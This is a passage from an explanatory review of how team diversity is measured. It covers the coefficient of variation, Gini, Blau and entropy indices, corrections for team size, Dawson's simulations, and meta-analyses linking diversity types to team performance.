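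Harrison and Klein give the example of two teams that each have an SD of 10, one with a mean of 40 and the other with a mean of 20. Their CVs are 0.25 and 0.5. If the figures are ages and the theory is that people of different ages hold different values, the two teams have the same separation, but the CV makes the second look twice as diverse. If the figures are pay in thousands of dollars and the theory is about resentment, the CV may well be the right index, because a gap of $10,000 is a bigger proportion of a small salary.

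### The CV on an agree-disagree scale

Surveys often ask people how strongly they agree with a statement and record the answers as numbers. Starting the scale at 0 instead of 1 for "strongly disagree" changes the mean, and therefore the CV, even though people's opinions are the same.

Two teams of eight answer a question on a scale from 0 to 4. In one, seven members answer 0 and one answers 1, so they almost completely agree. In the other, four answer 0 and four answer 4. The CV is 2.65 for the nearly unanimous team and 1.00 for the divided team. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, every score rises by 1 and the CVs fall to 0.29 and 0.67. The divided team now has the higher CV, although no one's opinion has changed. The SDs are 0.33 and 2.00 on both scales.

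Rewording the question has a similar effect. If seven people answer 1 and one answers 5 to "qualitative research is valuable", the CV is 0.88. If the survey instead asks whether qualitative research is worthless, and everyone answers consistently, the answers become seven 5s and one 1, and the CV falls to 0.29. A result that depends on such choices is not informative about the team. The Gini coefficient has the same problem because it also divides by the mean.

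### When nobody can have zero

For the CV to be a good index of disparity, the scale needs a true zero, and it also matters whether anyone in the team could be at zero. No one in a workplace is close to zero in age, and no one has zero pay where there is a minimum wage.

To see the effect, let scores run from l to u, with l above zero. For any given mean, the SD is greatest when every member is at one end or the other, so we need only consider teams with a share p of members at the top and the rest at the bottom. The mean of such a team is l + p(u − l), and its SD is (u − l)√(p(1 − p)). The CV is therefore

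CV = (u − l)√(p(1 − p)) / (l + p(u − l))

Setting the derivative of CV² to zero gives l − p(l + u) = 0, so the CV peaks when p = l/(l + u).

If l is zero, the CV peaks at p = 0, so it rises as fewer people share the top position, as Harrison and Klein's definition of disparity requires. If l is close to u, the CV peaks near p = 1/2, where separation is greatest. The CV therefore gradually changes from an index of disparity into something like an index of separation as the lowest possible score rises.

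For a team of eight in which everyone is either 25 or 65, the peak is at 25/90, or 28 per cent of the team, which is between two and three people. The table gives the exact scores, first for age and then for years above 25.

| Members aged 65 | CV of age | Gini of age | CV of years above 25 | Gini of years above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.441 | 0.146 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| Two | 0.495 | 0.214 | 1.73 | 0.750 |
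| Three | 0.484 | 0.234 | 1.29 | 0.625 |
| Four | 0.444 | 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The CV of age is almost the same for a team with one elder and seven young colleagues (0.441) as for a team split evenly between young and old (0.444). A researcher who thought that age brings authority, and wanted to know what happens when one person has all of it, would learn almost nothing from this index. The Gini is worse for this purpose because it gives the even split a clearly higher score than the team with one elder. *Let’s Fix Diversity Measurement for Continuous Variables* classes the CV as a measure of separation when researchers apply it to age or tenure, and these scores support that classification for age.

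Solanas and colleagues found the same problem with pay. They imagined ten people whose incomes could range from $25,000 to $60,000. When nine earn the minimum and one earns the maximum, the Gini is 0.11. When five earn the minimum and five earn the maximum, it is 0.21. They concluded that the Gini coefficient doesn't measure disparity unless the lowest possible value is zero, and proposed subtracting the minimum from every score first. The two Ginis then become 0.90 and 0.50, so the team with one high earner scores higher.

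But subtracting the minimum changes what the index measures. Someone who earns $60,000 among nine people on $25,000 makes up 10 per cent of the team and receives 21 per cent of the payroll, a surplus of 11 percentage points. In the even split, the better-paid half receives 71 per cent, a surplus of 21 points, so the original Gini accurately describes how the payroll is divided. After the subtraction, the index describes how the money above the minimum is divided, which may be what members care about if they take the minimum for granted and compete for the rest. The problem doesn't arise for influence in a meeting, where the lowest possible amount may really be none.

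### Spread and mean in a single number

The CV divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a high value can come from a large spread or a small mean. Sørensen (2002), in *The Use and Misuse of the Coefficient of Variation*, argued that this ambiguity had affected much of the research on tenure. An earlier review had covered 21 studies of differences in tenure, and 16 of them used the CV.

Researchers who explained the choice usually cited the sociologist Paul Allison's work on income inequality. Allison had wanted an index that would be the same in dollars and yen, that could compare inequality across different quantities, and that would fall if everyone received the same extra amount. Sørensen thought these were poor reasons for using the CV to study tenure. Researchers measure every team's tenure in years, so they have no units to convert. They can compare the effects of tenure and schooling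 with ordinary standardised coefficients. The idea that a given spread matters less in a team with a high average is a hypothesis about people, which a study should test rather than build into its measure.

The hypothesis is quite specific. A full model of how spread and average tenure affect turnover (the rate at which people leave) would be

turnover = α + β₁(1/m) + β₂(SD) + β₃(SD/m) + error

A study that includes only the CV keeps the β₃ term and sets β₁ and β₂ to zero, so it assumes that the mean and the spread affect turnover only through their ratio.

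The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation (SD) divided by the mean, can mislead when used for tenure, because people who have recently joined an organisation are more likely to leave. Suppose that two teams both have an SD of two years, but their mean tenures are two and eight years. Their CVs are 1 and 0.25. If the newer team loses more people simply because its members are new, a researcher will find that a high CV goes with high turnover and may blame diversity, even if spread has no effect. The CV also falls as a stable team ages. Four people with one year of service and four with five have a CV of 0.67, but ten years later the same eight people have a CV of 0.15, with the same gaps between them.

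Sørensen tested the point on 7,638 managers at American television stations between 1953 and 1988, and found that an apparent effect of diversity on turnover came from mean tenure. In a model with the CV alone, each additional unit of CV went with about 10 per cent more turnover (a significant coefficient of 0.096), in line with the usual finding that diverse teams lose more people. When he entered the SD and the mean separately, turnover fell by about 5.5 per cent for each extra year of mean tenure, and the SD had no significant effect.

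A third model let the effect of spread vary with the mean. If the CV were the right measure, spread should have mattered less in teams with long average tenure, but it mattered more. Sørensen had no established theory to explain this, but suggested that a large spread in a long-serving team may indicate a few newcomers among many veterans. He also warned that the pattern might be particular to television stations. The study shows that a significant effect of the CV can't establish that differences in tenure do harm, though it doesn't show that they are harmless everywhere.

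The remedy is to enter the SD and the mean as separate variables, and to add their interaction if there is reason to expect one. Even when disparity is the right concept and the CV is the right index, the mean should be included alongside the CV. Teams with a high CV in pay will often have low average pay, so a study of pay disparity and resignations that omits average pay can't show whether people left because pay was unequal or because it was low.

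### Teams of different sizes

The teams compared so far all have eight members, but real samples mix large and small teams. The highest possible Blau score is 0.67 for a team of three and 0.875 for a team of eight, even though every member is of a different kind in both. The maximum of each disparity index also rises with team size. When one person holds everything, the Gini is 0.67 in a team of three and 0.90 in a team of ten, while the CV rises from 1.41 to 3.

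Biemann and Kearney (2010), in *Size does matter*, used simulated data to show that all six indices are biased when teams in a sample differ in size. Suppose a company forms teams at random from a workforce that is half engineers and half economists, which gives the workforce a Blau score of 0.50. A team of three will be all of one kind a quarter of the time, with a score of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, with a score of 0.44, so the average is 0.33. For teams of eight, the average is 0.44. A researcher would find that larger teams are more diverse, even though the company formed all of them in the same way. If larger teams also get more done because they have more people, the researcher could wrongly attribute the extra output to diversity.

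Biemann and Kearney offered corrected formulas. They multiply Blau's index by n/(n − 1), which is the same as drawing two people without replacement, so nobody can be drawn twice. The averages for the teams of three and eight both become 0.50, as in the workforce. The maximum becomes 1 for a team of any size, provided there are at least as many kinds as members. Among the experience teams, Team B's score rises from 0.875 to 1, Team A's from 0.50 to 0.57 and Team C's from 0.22 to 0.25.

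The usual adjustments to the other indices follow the same logic:

- For the SD, divide by n − 1 instead of n before taking the square root. The CV then uses this SD. Solanas and colleagues note that this removes only part of the SD's bias, because the rest depends on the shape of the distribution.
- For the Gini coefficient, and for the version of mean Euclidean distance that uses plain gaps, average over pairs of different people, of which there are n(n − 1), instead of over all n² pairings.
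- Entropy has no exact correction, only approximate ones.

A correction is appropriate when the researcher is using the team as a sample to estimate the diversity of a larger group, such as the workforce in the example. It is also appropriate when only some members answer a survey. If five of eight respond, multiplying their Blau score by 5/4 estimates the chance that two different members of the whole team are of different kinds. Multiplying the result by 7/8 estimates the Blau score for all eight. Both steps assume that the people who didn't respond are like those who did.

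If the researcher has data on every member and wants to describe the team itself, there is nothing to estimate, and the n − 1 correction can mislead. Two people at opposite ends of the seven-year scale have an SD of 3.5 with n in the denominator, the same as Team A's. With n − 1, their SD is 4.95 and Team A's is 3.74, so the pair looks much more divided than the team of eight, although both are split as sharply as possible.

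For variety, the uncorrected Blau score may suit the theory better. Eight people from eight disciplines know more kinds of things than three people from three, and their uncorrected scores are 0.875 and 0.67, whereas both corrected scores are 1. A researcher who expects variety to help by adding knowledge would therefore lose part of the effect by correcting. One who is interested in how often a member meets someone with different training should use the corrected score, because it excludes pairing members with themselves. In either case, it helps to include team size as a separate variable, for the same reason that Sørensen wanted the mean included.

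Another option is to divide each index by the highest value a team of that size could reach. Solanas and colleagues worked out these limits, which are sometimes lower than the standard formulas suggest. Four people can't spread evenly over three categories, so their highest possible Blau score is 0.625, not 0.67. On a personality scale from 0 to 48, the SD can reach 24 in a team with an even number of members but only 22.63 in a team of three. *Why Diversity Measures Are Not Comparable (and How to Fix It)* proposes rescaling the indices this way for every type of diversity, so that all scores run from 0 to 1.

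Rescaling expresses a team's scores as percentages of their maximums, such as 90 per cent for separation and 30 per cent for variety, but those percentages don't have a common unit. A team at 50 per cent on both does not have equal amounts of separation and variety in any sense that would predict their effects. Like the correction to Blau's index, rescaling also removes from the score any advantage in knowledge that a larger team may have.

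## What simulations and reviews of practice show about the measures

These differences between indices matter more if a poor choice of index often changes a study's result. In his doctoral thesis at Aston University, *Measurement of work group diversity*, Dawson (2011) tried to find out how often this happens, using simulated teams and then about 720 real ones. He first revised Harrison and Klein's typology, which he thought was a good start but incomplete.

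### Dawson's objections to the typology

Harrison and Klein apply separation to attributes that lie on a continuum, and variety to unordered categories. Nationality doesn't lie on a continuum, so it fits only their definition of variety, yet most researchers who study nationality or ethnicity expect it to divide people. Researchers measure values on a continuum, so differences in values count as separation. But some argue that people with different values debate the task more carefully and so make better decisions, which is the kind of benefit Harrison and Klein expect from variety.

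The schoolboys had no real conflict of values, yet a label was enough to make them favour others with the same supposed taste in painters. A defender of the typology could argue that researchers should find out what nationality stands for in a team, such as a difference in values, and measure that instead. This would work if people divide by nationality because their values differ, but not if the label alone divides them.

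The link between types and scales has also misled researchers. Dawson cites two 2009 papers by Kearney and colleagues on age differences in teams. The researchers expected age to work as variety, so they followed Harrison and Klein's advice to use Blau's index. If each year of age is a category, that index treats people aged 30 and 31 as no more alike than people aged 30 and 60.

Dawson also objected that the typology doesn't fit the categorisation-elaboration model, in which the same difference can both divide a team and inform it. He found the definition of variety ambiguous too. Suppose that one team of six has two engineers, two accountants and two salespeople, while another has three engineers, an accountant, a salesperson and a lawyer. The first team is spread more evenly across its professions, but the second covers more of them. Blau's index is 0.67 for both teams (1 − 3 × (1/3)²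 for the first and 1 − (1/2)² − 3 × (1/6)² for the second, for which Dawson mistakenly prints 0.64). Entropy is higher for the second team, at 1.24 against 1.10.

Dawson's last complaint is that Harrison and Klein recommend two indices for each type of diversity without giving a reason to prefer either. Researchers have had to find their own reasons, some of them poor. For example, a later study relied on a warning against Blau's index that Dawson traced to a misreading of Allison, who had been writing about the Gini coefficient.

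### Range and spread

Dawson split variety into range and spread. Range is how much of the scale, or how many of the categories, a team covers. Spread also depends on how evenly the members are distributed. On a scale from 1 to 7, a team with scores of 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 has more range but less spread than a team with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

He then chose one index for each combination of type and scale. In the table below, an ordinal scale has ordered grades that may not be equally far apart, such as ranks or the answers to a single agree-disagree question.

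| Type | Ratio scale | Interval scale | Ordinal scale | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Average gap between pairs of members | Average gap between pairs of members | 4ΣFᵢ(1 − Fᵢ)/(k − 1) | Blau's index × n/(n − 1) |
| Variety: range | Highest score minus lowest | Highest score minus lowest | Highest grade minus lowest | Number of categories present |
| Variety: spread | R²/(g(n − 1)L) | R²/(g(n − 1)L) | Entropy × range | Entropy |
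| Disparity | CV | SD/(mean − lowest possible score) | None | None |

Here Fᵢ is the share of members at or below grade i, and k is the number of grades. R is the team's range, g is the largest gap between neighbouring members, and L is the length of the whole scale. For the scores 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7, R is 6, g is 3 and L is 6, so the spread is 36/(3 × 4 × 6), or 0.50. For the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the spread is 16/(1 × 4 × 6), or 0.67.

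For separation, Dawson preferred gaps between pairs to the SD because people compare themselves with their colleagues, not with the team's average. For disparity, he preferred the CV to the Gini because it rises more steeply as the resource becomes concentrated in one person. For variety, he preferred entropy to the Blau score because it rises more when a team gains a new category. For example, if a team with members from categories A, A, B, B and C replaces a B with a D, its entropy rises from 1.05 to 1.33 and its Blau score only from 0.64 to 0.72.

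The revised scheme also has weaknesses. The spread formula uses only the largest gap, so two quite different teams can get the same score. On the seven-year scale of experience, a team with 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7 years scores 0.50, and so does a team with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 7, although half of the first team's members have the maximum seven years.

Dawson's index of separation for categories is harder to defend. It is highest when every member belongs to a different category, so eight people of eight nationalities score 1, while four Germans and four Italians score 0.57. But Dawson treats nationality as separation because of social categorisation theory, which implies that a split into two equal groups is more dangerous.

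Dawson acknowledged that treating all nationalities as equally far apart is also crude. He suggested weighting each pair of team members by the distance between their categories. Researchers could, for example, use surveys of national cultures to measure the distance between two countries. A Canadian and an American would then add less to a team's separation than a Briton and a Chinese colleague.

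### What the wrong index costs

In each simulation, Dawson generated a set of teams, scored them with one index, and created an outcome that had a known correlation with the score. He then scored the same teams with other indices to see how much of the correlation remained. He used teams of 3, 6, 10 and 20 members, samples of 50 to 1,000 teams, and true correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which gave 236,800 data sets in all.

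The table shows his results for ratio scales when the true correlation is 0.30. Each cell gives the average observed correlation, followed by the statistical power, the share of simulated studies with a significant result.

| What affects the outcome | Average pair gap | Range | Spread | CV | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.30 (86%) | 0.26 (80%) | 0.20 (65%) | 0.09 (34%) | 0.30 (86%) |
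| Range | 0.26 (80%) | 0.30 (86%) | 0.19 (62%) | 0.09 (35%) | 0.27 (81%) |
| Spread | 0.20 (65%) | 0.19 (62%) | 0.30 (87%) | 0.03 (18%) | 0.18 (60%) |
| Disparity | 0.10 (35%) | 0.09 (35%) | 0.03 (19%) | 0.33 (84%) | 0.11 (40%) |

The standard deviation measures separation as well as the average gap between pairs of team members does, so the choice between them hardly matters. Using an index for the wrong type of diversity is a much bigger problem because it can weaken the observed correlation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs about 85 teams, but about 194 if the wrong index reduces the correlation to 0.20.

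Using the wrong measure also weakens correlations more in larger teams. When separation matters but the researcher measures spread, a correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.27 in teams of three and to 0.13 in teams of twenty. Three people can't form many different patterns, so the indices mostly give similar values.

For categories, Blau's index and entropy are almost interchangeable. When Dawson generated an outcome from either one, the other had a correlation of 0.29 with it. A simple count of categories had a correlation of only 0.20 with an outcome based on the corrected Blau score. The choice between the two indices therefore matters little, but their similarity is a problem for Dawson's scheme, which uses the corrected Blau score for separation and entropy for spread. If the two scores are nearly the same for every team, a study of nationality can't use them to tell whether nationality divides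 team members or gives them more information to share. Researchers would have to observe distrust and information exchange directly.

The figures for the CV probably understate how well it performs. They average over three distributions of scores. In the normal one, many values were close to zero, which makes any index that divides by the mean unstable. With evenly distributed scores, the CV recovered 0.19 of the 0.30 when separation was the type of diversity that mattered.

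Dawson's results for the Gini coefficient are stranger. When separation helped, the Gini tended to indicate that it did harm. When disparity as measured by the CV had a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, the Gini's correlation was only 0.12 in heavily skewed data, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between the two indices. Wei and colleagues simulated pay in teams of 5 to 15 people and found an average correlation above 0.94 between the CV and the Gini, even when pay was skewed. Wei's result is easier to believe because the two formulas are so similar. Dawson's may come from an error in how he calculated the Gini, so his figures aren't a good reason to avoid it.

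In both simulations, the SD was a poor substitute for an index of disparity. Its average correlation with the CV, the Gini and two similar indices ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 in the study by Wei and colleagues. The correlation was lowest when pay was skewed and the best-paid person could earn 1,000 times as much as the worst-paid. Among top managers at 3,929 public companies, the average ratio was only about nine to one, so the SD is likely to follow these indices more closely in ordinary management teams.

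Simulations like these show how much a mistake would change the results if a given type of diversity affected performance. They can't show which type does, because the researcher decides that when creating the data.

### Dawson's eight sets of real teams

For evidence from working life, Dawson used eight existing data sets. Five covered British health care teams, one the top managers of manufacturing companies, and two groups of business students. He tested well over 200 relationships on which earlier research was fairly consistent, such as age differences harming cooperation and a mix of occupations helping innovation. If his indices were better, they should have produced stronger effects in the expected direction.

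He concluded that they were at least as good as the alternatives and usually better, but the margins were small. For age in years, the average standardised coefficient was −0.05 with the average pair gap, −0.03 with the SD and +0.02 with the range. Three of 32 relationships were significant with his index and one with the SD. Chance alone would produce one or two.

Other results went against the theory. In the two data sets that recorded age in bands, age differences were associated with slightly better outcomes on average, whichever index Dawson used. They were associated with much better outcomes among the master's students, but he excluded those results as out of line with the rest. This may have been right, since nearly all of the students were close in age, but it removed evidence against the prediction he was using to judge the indices.

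The test treats the index that shows the most harmful effect as the best index of separation. Dawson recognised that this makes sense only if separation does harm. Where the true effect is near zero, differences between indices are mostly noise. He didn't test disparity on real teams, because he found too little earlier evidence about its effects to know what to expect.

### What researchers use in practice

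The mismatch that *Let's Fix Diversity Measurement for Continuous Variables* found in studies of age and tenure comes mainly from their reliance on the CV and the SD, which seems to be the most common mistake in published work. By the figures from Dawson's simulation, a true correlation of 0.30 between spread and performance would appear as 0.18 with the SD and 0.03 with the CV. A study that used either index and found no benefit from mixed ages is therefore weak evidence that variety of experience doesn't help, and one that found harm may have detected separation.

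The preprint classes the coefficient of variation (CV) as an index of separation, while Harrison and Klein class it as an index of disparity. The disagreement is largely about which attribute people have in mind. The CV works as an index of disparity for power, since a member might have almost none, but not for age.

Dawson's simulation fits this explanation. When the true correlation with separation was 0.30, the CV gave 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where no one can score zero, and far less on his ratio scales. Tenure is less clear-cut than age, because a new recruit has almost none. The CV of tenure can therefore be highest in a team of recruits with a single veteran, as an index of disparity should be. But the CV isn't an index of variety for either attribute, so the mismatch the preprint reports remains.

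Its remedy is the Coverage and Evenness Index. The index concerns how much of the scale a team covers and how evenly its members fill it, which is close to what Dawson calls spread. Like his formula for spread, it uses members' exact ages or years of service. In a simulation, the new index gave more statistical power than the established measures. This advantage should be greatest when variety is what affects performance. Researchers can calculate the index with the free R package divMetrics.

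Similar mismatches occur with other attributes. *When Does Educational Level Diversity Foster Team Creativity?* applies the CV to education on a scale from 1 (high school or below) to 5 (doctorate or above). A team split evenly between the two lowest grades has a CV of 0.33, while a team split evenly between the two highest has a CV of 0.11. Both teams span one step of the scale, but the less educated team appears three times as diverse. If better-educated teams are also more creative, the CV could make diversity look harmful.

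Buengeler, Piccolo and Locklear (2021), in *LMX Differentiation and Group Outcomes*, found the same confusion in research on leadership. Leaders usually get on better with some subordinates than with others, and researchers disagree about whether this hurts the team. Some describe it as a split between an in-group and an out-group, some as a leader adapting to people's different roles, and some as a few favourites getting most of the attention. These descriptions correspond to separation, variety and disparity, but researchers have mostly measured all three with the SD or the variance. Buengeler and her co-authors suggest that this is one reason the findings conflict.

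### Putting every index on a scale from 0 to 1

Even the right indices are in different units, such as years for separation and a ratio for disparity. *Why Diversity Measures Are Not Comparable (and How to Fix It)* divides each of Dawson's indices by its maximum. The paper argues that this makes it easier to interpret coefficients, to follow teams over time, and to use several types of diversity in one model, including models that search for the best way to assign people to teams.

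Here is the result for the three teams of eight with different years of experience.

| Type | Team A: four at 0, four at 7 | Team B: one at each level | Team C: seven at 0, one at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Variety (spread) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Disparity | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

Scores in the same row are easy to compare, and would be just as easy to compare if some teams were smaller. But when all teams are the same size, rescaling an index changes only its units, so its correlation with performance stays the same.

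Comparing scores in different rows is riskier. Suppose a company forms teams of eight at random from a large workforce in which every level of experience from zero to seven years is equally common. The average team will have about 66 per cent of the highest possible separation but only about a quarter of the highest possible disparity. A score of 0.50 is therefore below the average for random teams on separation but about twice the average on disparity. A program that assigns people to teams and treats the two scores as equivalent would allow a very unusual concentration of experience in order to avoid an ordinary level of separation.

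Some attributes, such as age, also lack a natural maximum, so the researcher has to choose the ends of the scale. Changing them from 25 and 65 to 20 and 70 lowers every team's separation score by a fifth. Two studies can then report different scores for identical teams, which rescaling was meant to prevent.

### Adding the scores together

Even when the scores share a scale, adding them up to measure overall diversity can give very different teams similar totals. In the table, Team A and Team C have totals of 1.52 and 1.58, but Team A consists of two equal camps and Team C of seven novices and a veteran. The total would be useful only if those two situations had similar effects.

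This is why Harrison and Klein opposed adding the types together. Suppose that variety has a correlation of 0.30 with performance, separation has a correlation of −0.30, and the two are unrelated. Their sum then has a correlation of zero with performance. A researcher who used the total would conclude that diversity makes no difference, even though variety and separation each have a substantial effect.

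A total across several attributes, such as age, gender and profession, also hides any faultline.

### Asking members how diverse their team is

Another shortcut is to ask team members how much they differ instead of calculating an index. Perceptions do matter. Harrison, Price and colleagues, in *Time, Teams, and Task Performance* (2002), collected four rounds of data from 144 student project teams. They found that actual differences affected team cohesion through the differences that members perceived, and that cohesion in turn affected performance.

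That makes perceived diversity a step between a team's composition and its results, so a researcher who wants to study it has to record who the members are as well as ask them how diverse they think the team is. Members who have just had a bitter argument may describe their team as diverse because of the argument, and a researcher who relied only on their answers could mistake an effect for a cause. Members may also fail to notice variety. If each of them knows something that the others don't and nobody mentions it, they may all report that they know much the same things.

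Asking members how diverse their team is also leaves them to decide what "diverse" means. One person may think of opposing opinions and another of different training, and their average answer measures neither. Questionnaires can be more specific. *The Development and Validation of a Cognitive Diversity Scale* presents 15 questions in four groups for academic research teams in China. But researchers often define cognitive diversity to include both knowledge and values, so a single score for it would again combine variety with separation. The framework by Buengeler and colleagues avoids this by listing a separate direct measure for each type of diversity. For example, a survey could ask whether a team has two opposing camps, whether everyone has a distinct role, and whether a few people get most of the leader's time.

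### Noise in rating scales

Researchers usually measure opinions and values with rating scales, which people don't answer with perfect consistency. Someone may choose 4 one day and 3 the next without changing their mind. This noise makes a team look slightly divided even when all its members hold exactly the same view.

Noise does more damage to a measure of separation than to the original ratings. Suppose that people's true opinions have a variance of τ² and the noise has a variance of ε². The reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that reflects real differences, is

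ρ = τ²/(τ² + ε²)

Now form teams of n people at random, assume that opinions and noise both follow a normal distribution, and calculate the variance of the ratings in each team. Across teams, the true variance of opinion has a variance of 2τ⁴/(n − 1), the observed variance has a variance of 2(τ² + ε²)²/(n − 1), and the covariance between the two is 2τ⁴/(n − 1). The reliability of the team scores is the squared correlation between true and observed values, which simplifies to

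τ⁴/(τ² + ε²)² = ρ²

Larger teams don't make separation scores more reliable, because team size cancels out. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80, which most researchers would consider good, gives separation scores with a reliability of only 0.64, and one with a reliability of 0.70 gives 0.49. Some of Dawson's scales had reliabilities above 0.95, so the loss would be small for them.

Real teams aren't random. If some are deeply split and others unanimous, the true differences between teams are larger and easier to detect. If people tend to join teams whose members already agree with them, the differences are smaller. If that halved the true variance within every team while the noise stayed the same, the figure of 0.64 would fall to 0.44, and a true correlation of 0.30 between separation and performance would appear as 0.20, even with the right index.

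## What meta-analyses of team performance show

Dawson's simulations used correlations of up to 0.5, but researchers find much smaller ones in real teams. In meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, the correlation between a team's diversity and its performance is usually between −0.1 and 0.1. The square of the correlation is the share of the differences in performance that diversity accounts for, which is about 0.5 per cent for a correlation of 0.07 and 1 per cent for 0.1.

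It may help to think about pairs of teams. If diversity and performance both follow a normal distribution, and we compare two teams at random, the chance that the more diverse one performs better is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This comes to 52 per cent for a correlation of 0.07, 53 per cent for 0.1 and 60 per cent for 0.3.

A single study will usually miss an effect this small. It would need about 1,600 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07. The studies that Reinert and colleagues reviewed averaged about 85 teams, and a study of that size would detect it about one time in ten. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it averages many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

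The average may mislead, though, if the studies measured different things. Suppose ten studies of members' professions each find a correlation of 0.10, and ten studies of members' values each find −0.10. The average is zero, which is wrong for both. Most meta-analyses sort studies by attribute, into groups such as "demographic" or "job-related". A job-related group can include studies that measured variety of profession with Blau's index and studies that measured tenure with the CV, so its average mixes types of diversity that the original researchers never separated.

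### Demographic diversity sorted by type

Wei, Liu and Chen (2015) tested the typology most directly in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Team Demographic Diversity and Team Performance*, published in Chinese. They combined 345 correlations from 137 studies of 79,639 teams and sorted the correlations into Harrison and Klein's three types according to the index each study had used.

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, report average correlations with team performance, corrected for measurement error. The correlation was 0.07 for variety, −0.04 for separation and 0.00 for disparity. Only the correlation for variety was statistically significant.

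This gives some support to Harrison and Klein, who expected variety to help. If the three types were equally common, averaging them would give 0.01, which would hide the benefit of variety. But that benefit is only 0.07 even when variety is analysed separately.

Variety was more strongly linked to innovation than to general performance, and it was more useful in top management and research and development teams than in ordinary work teams. Both results fit the idea that variety helps by adding knowledge. Disparity also had a more positive link with innovation than with general performance, which is harder to explain if disparity makes people keep their ideas to themselves.

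We can probably infer little from the results for separation and disparity about teams such as Team S, with its two opposed camps, or Team D, with its one eminent professor. The SD and the CV require numerical data, which among demographic attributes mostly means age and tenure, and these may be poor stand-ins for opinion or authority. To learn what happens when members have opposed values or unequal power, we need meta-analyses of those attributes.

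### The largest meta-analysis

Wallrich and colleagues produced a registered report, so reviewers accepted their plan before data collection began. This makes it harder to adjust hypotheses to fit the results. They searched in 13 languages and narrowed about 70,000 records to 615 reports with 2,638 correlations. They included teams of roughly 3 to 25 people and left out most student teams. Nearly half of the studies were about management teams.

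| Group | Attributes | Average correlation with performance | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Mainly gender, age, nationality, and race or ethnicity | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Education level, degree subject, values, personality, intelligence | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Professional function, tenure | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |
| All | | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 |

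All four average correlations are positive and statistically significant, but very small. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, and all four are significantly below that. With a correlation of 0.024, the more diverse of two teams performs better about 51 per cent of the time.

The correlations between diversity and performance vary widely around the averages. After allowing for sampling error, Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80 per cent of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22. Diversity therefore seems to noticeably help or harm performance, depending on the case.

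#### Whether the type of index mattered

The groups in the table mix Harrison and Klein's types. The cognitive group, for example, combines differences in values, which are usually separation, with differences in degree subject, which are variety. But Wallrich and colleagues coded whether each study used an index of variety or of separation, and predicted that variety would have the more positive correlation. They found no significant difference, and the type of index explained only 0.04 per cent of the variation in the correlations.

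This result is only limited evidence against the typology because the test was weak, as Wallrich and colleagues acknowledged. Researchers tend to use one type of index for each attribute. They nearly always measure race and ethnicity with an index of variety, and often measure age and tenure with the SD or the CV. Comparing the two types of index therefore largely meant comparing race or gender with age or tenure.

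Their coding also differs from Harrison and Klein's, because it counts the CV as an index of separation. More of the correlations came from the CV (16 per cent of the total) than from the SD (13.5 per cent). Wallrich and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at disparity, such as studies of status, authority or salary. So we can't tell from their data whether the three types have different effects.

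Comparing indices within one attribute is better, but this was feasible only for age, tenure and education level, where each type of index accounted for at least a tenth of the correlations. For tenure, the average correlation was 0.092 with indices of variety and 0.027 with indices of separation, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Wallrich and colleagues found no such trend for age or education level.

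Variety alone could have produced both tenure figures, because an index of separation also picks up some variety. The smaller figure therefore doesn't show that separation helps. If the SD and the CV weaken a correlation with variety by the same factors as in Dawson's simulation, 0.092 becomes 0.055 with the SD and 0.009 with the CV. Mixing the two indices in the proportions found across the whole data set gives about 0.03, close to the 0.027 that Wallrich and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the estimates are imprecise and the mix of indices for tenure may be different.

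#### Complex and creative work

The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 in R&D teams and 0.020 in other teams, and the gap between creative and other outcomes was almost the same size. Cognitive and job-related diversity also had a more positive link with performance on complex tasks, but demographic diversity did not. These differences are in the direction that information-processing theories predict, but the average correlation stayed below 0.1 even for the work that should benefit most.

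Wallrich and colleagues also wanted to test whether diversity helps more when members feel safe to speak up. Too few studies reported how safe members felt, and those that did described only teams with a good climate. The conditions that matter most in the categorisation-elaboration model are therefore missing from the largest collection of evidence.

#### Publication bias

Researchers may be more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, which would distort any average of published studies. Wallrich and colleagues found little sign that this had inflated their estimates overall. For demographic diversity, however, significant negative correlations appeared only about a third as often as expected, so the true average may be below 0.014, and possibly below zero.

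Studies that set out to test the effect of diversity reported stronger correlations than studies that included it as a background variable. Someone who reads only the papers with "diversity" in the title will probably overestimate its effect.

### One type, opposite results

In *Getting Specific about Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships*, Bell, Villado and colleagues (2011) drew on 92 studies. They examined each attribute separately and, where they had enough studies, distinguished the types within it. The table shows their main averages, as listed in *Composition considerations for fluid teams* (Driskell, Funke and colleagues, 2024). The figures for age, gender and race come from studies outside the laboratory.

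| Attribute | Separation | Variety | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional function | | 0.11 | |
| Educational background | | 0.01 | |
| Tenure in the organisation | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gender | −0.01 | −0.09 | |
| Race | | −0.13 | |

For tenure, variety correlates more positively with team performance than separation does, as Harrison and Klein would expect, but for age the order is reversed. None of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so neither pattern means much.

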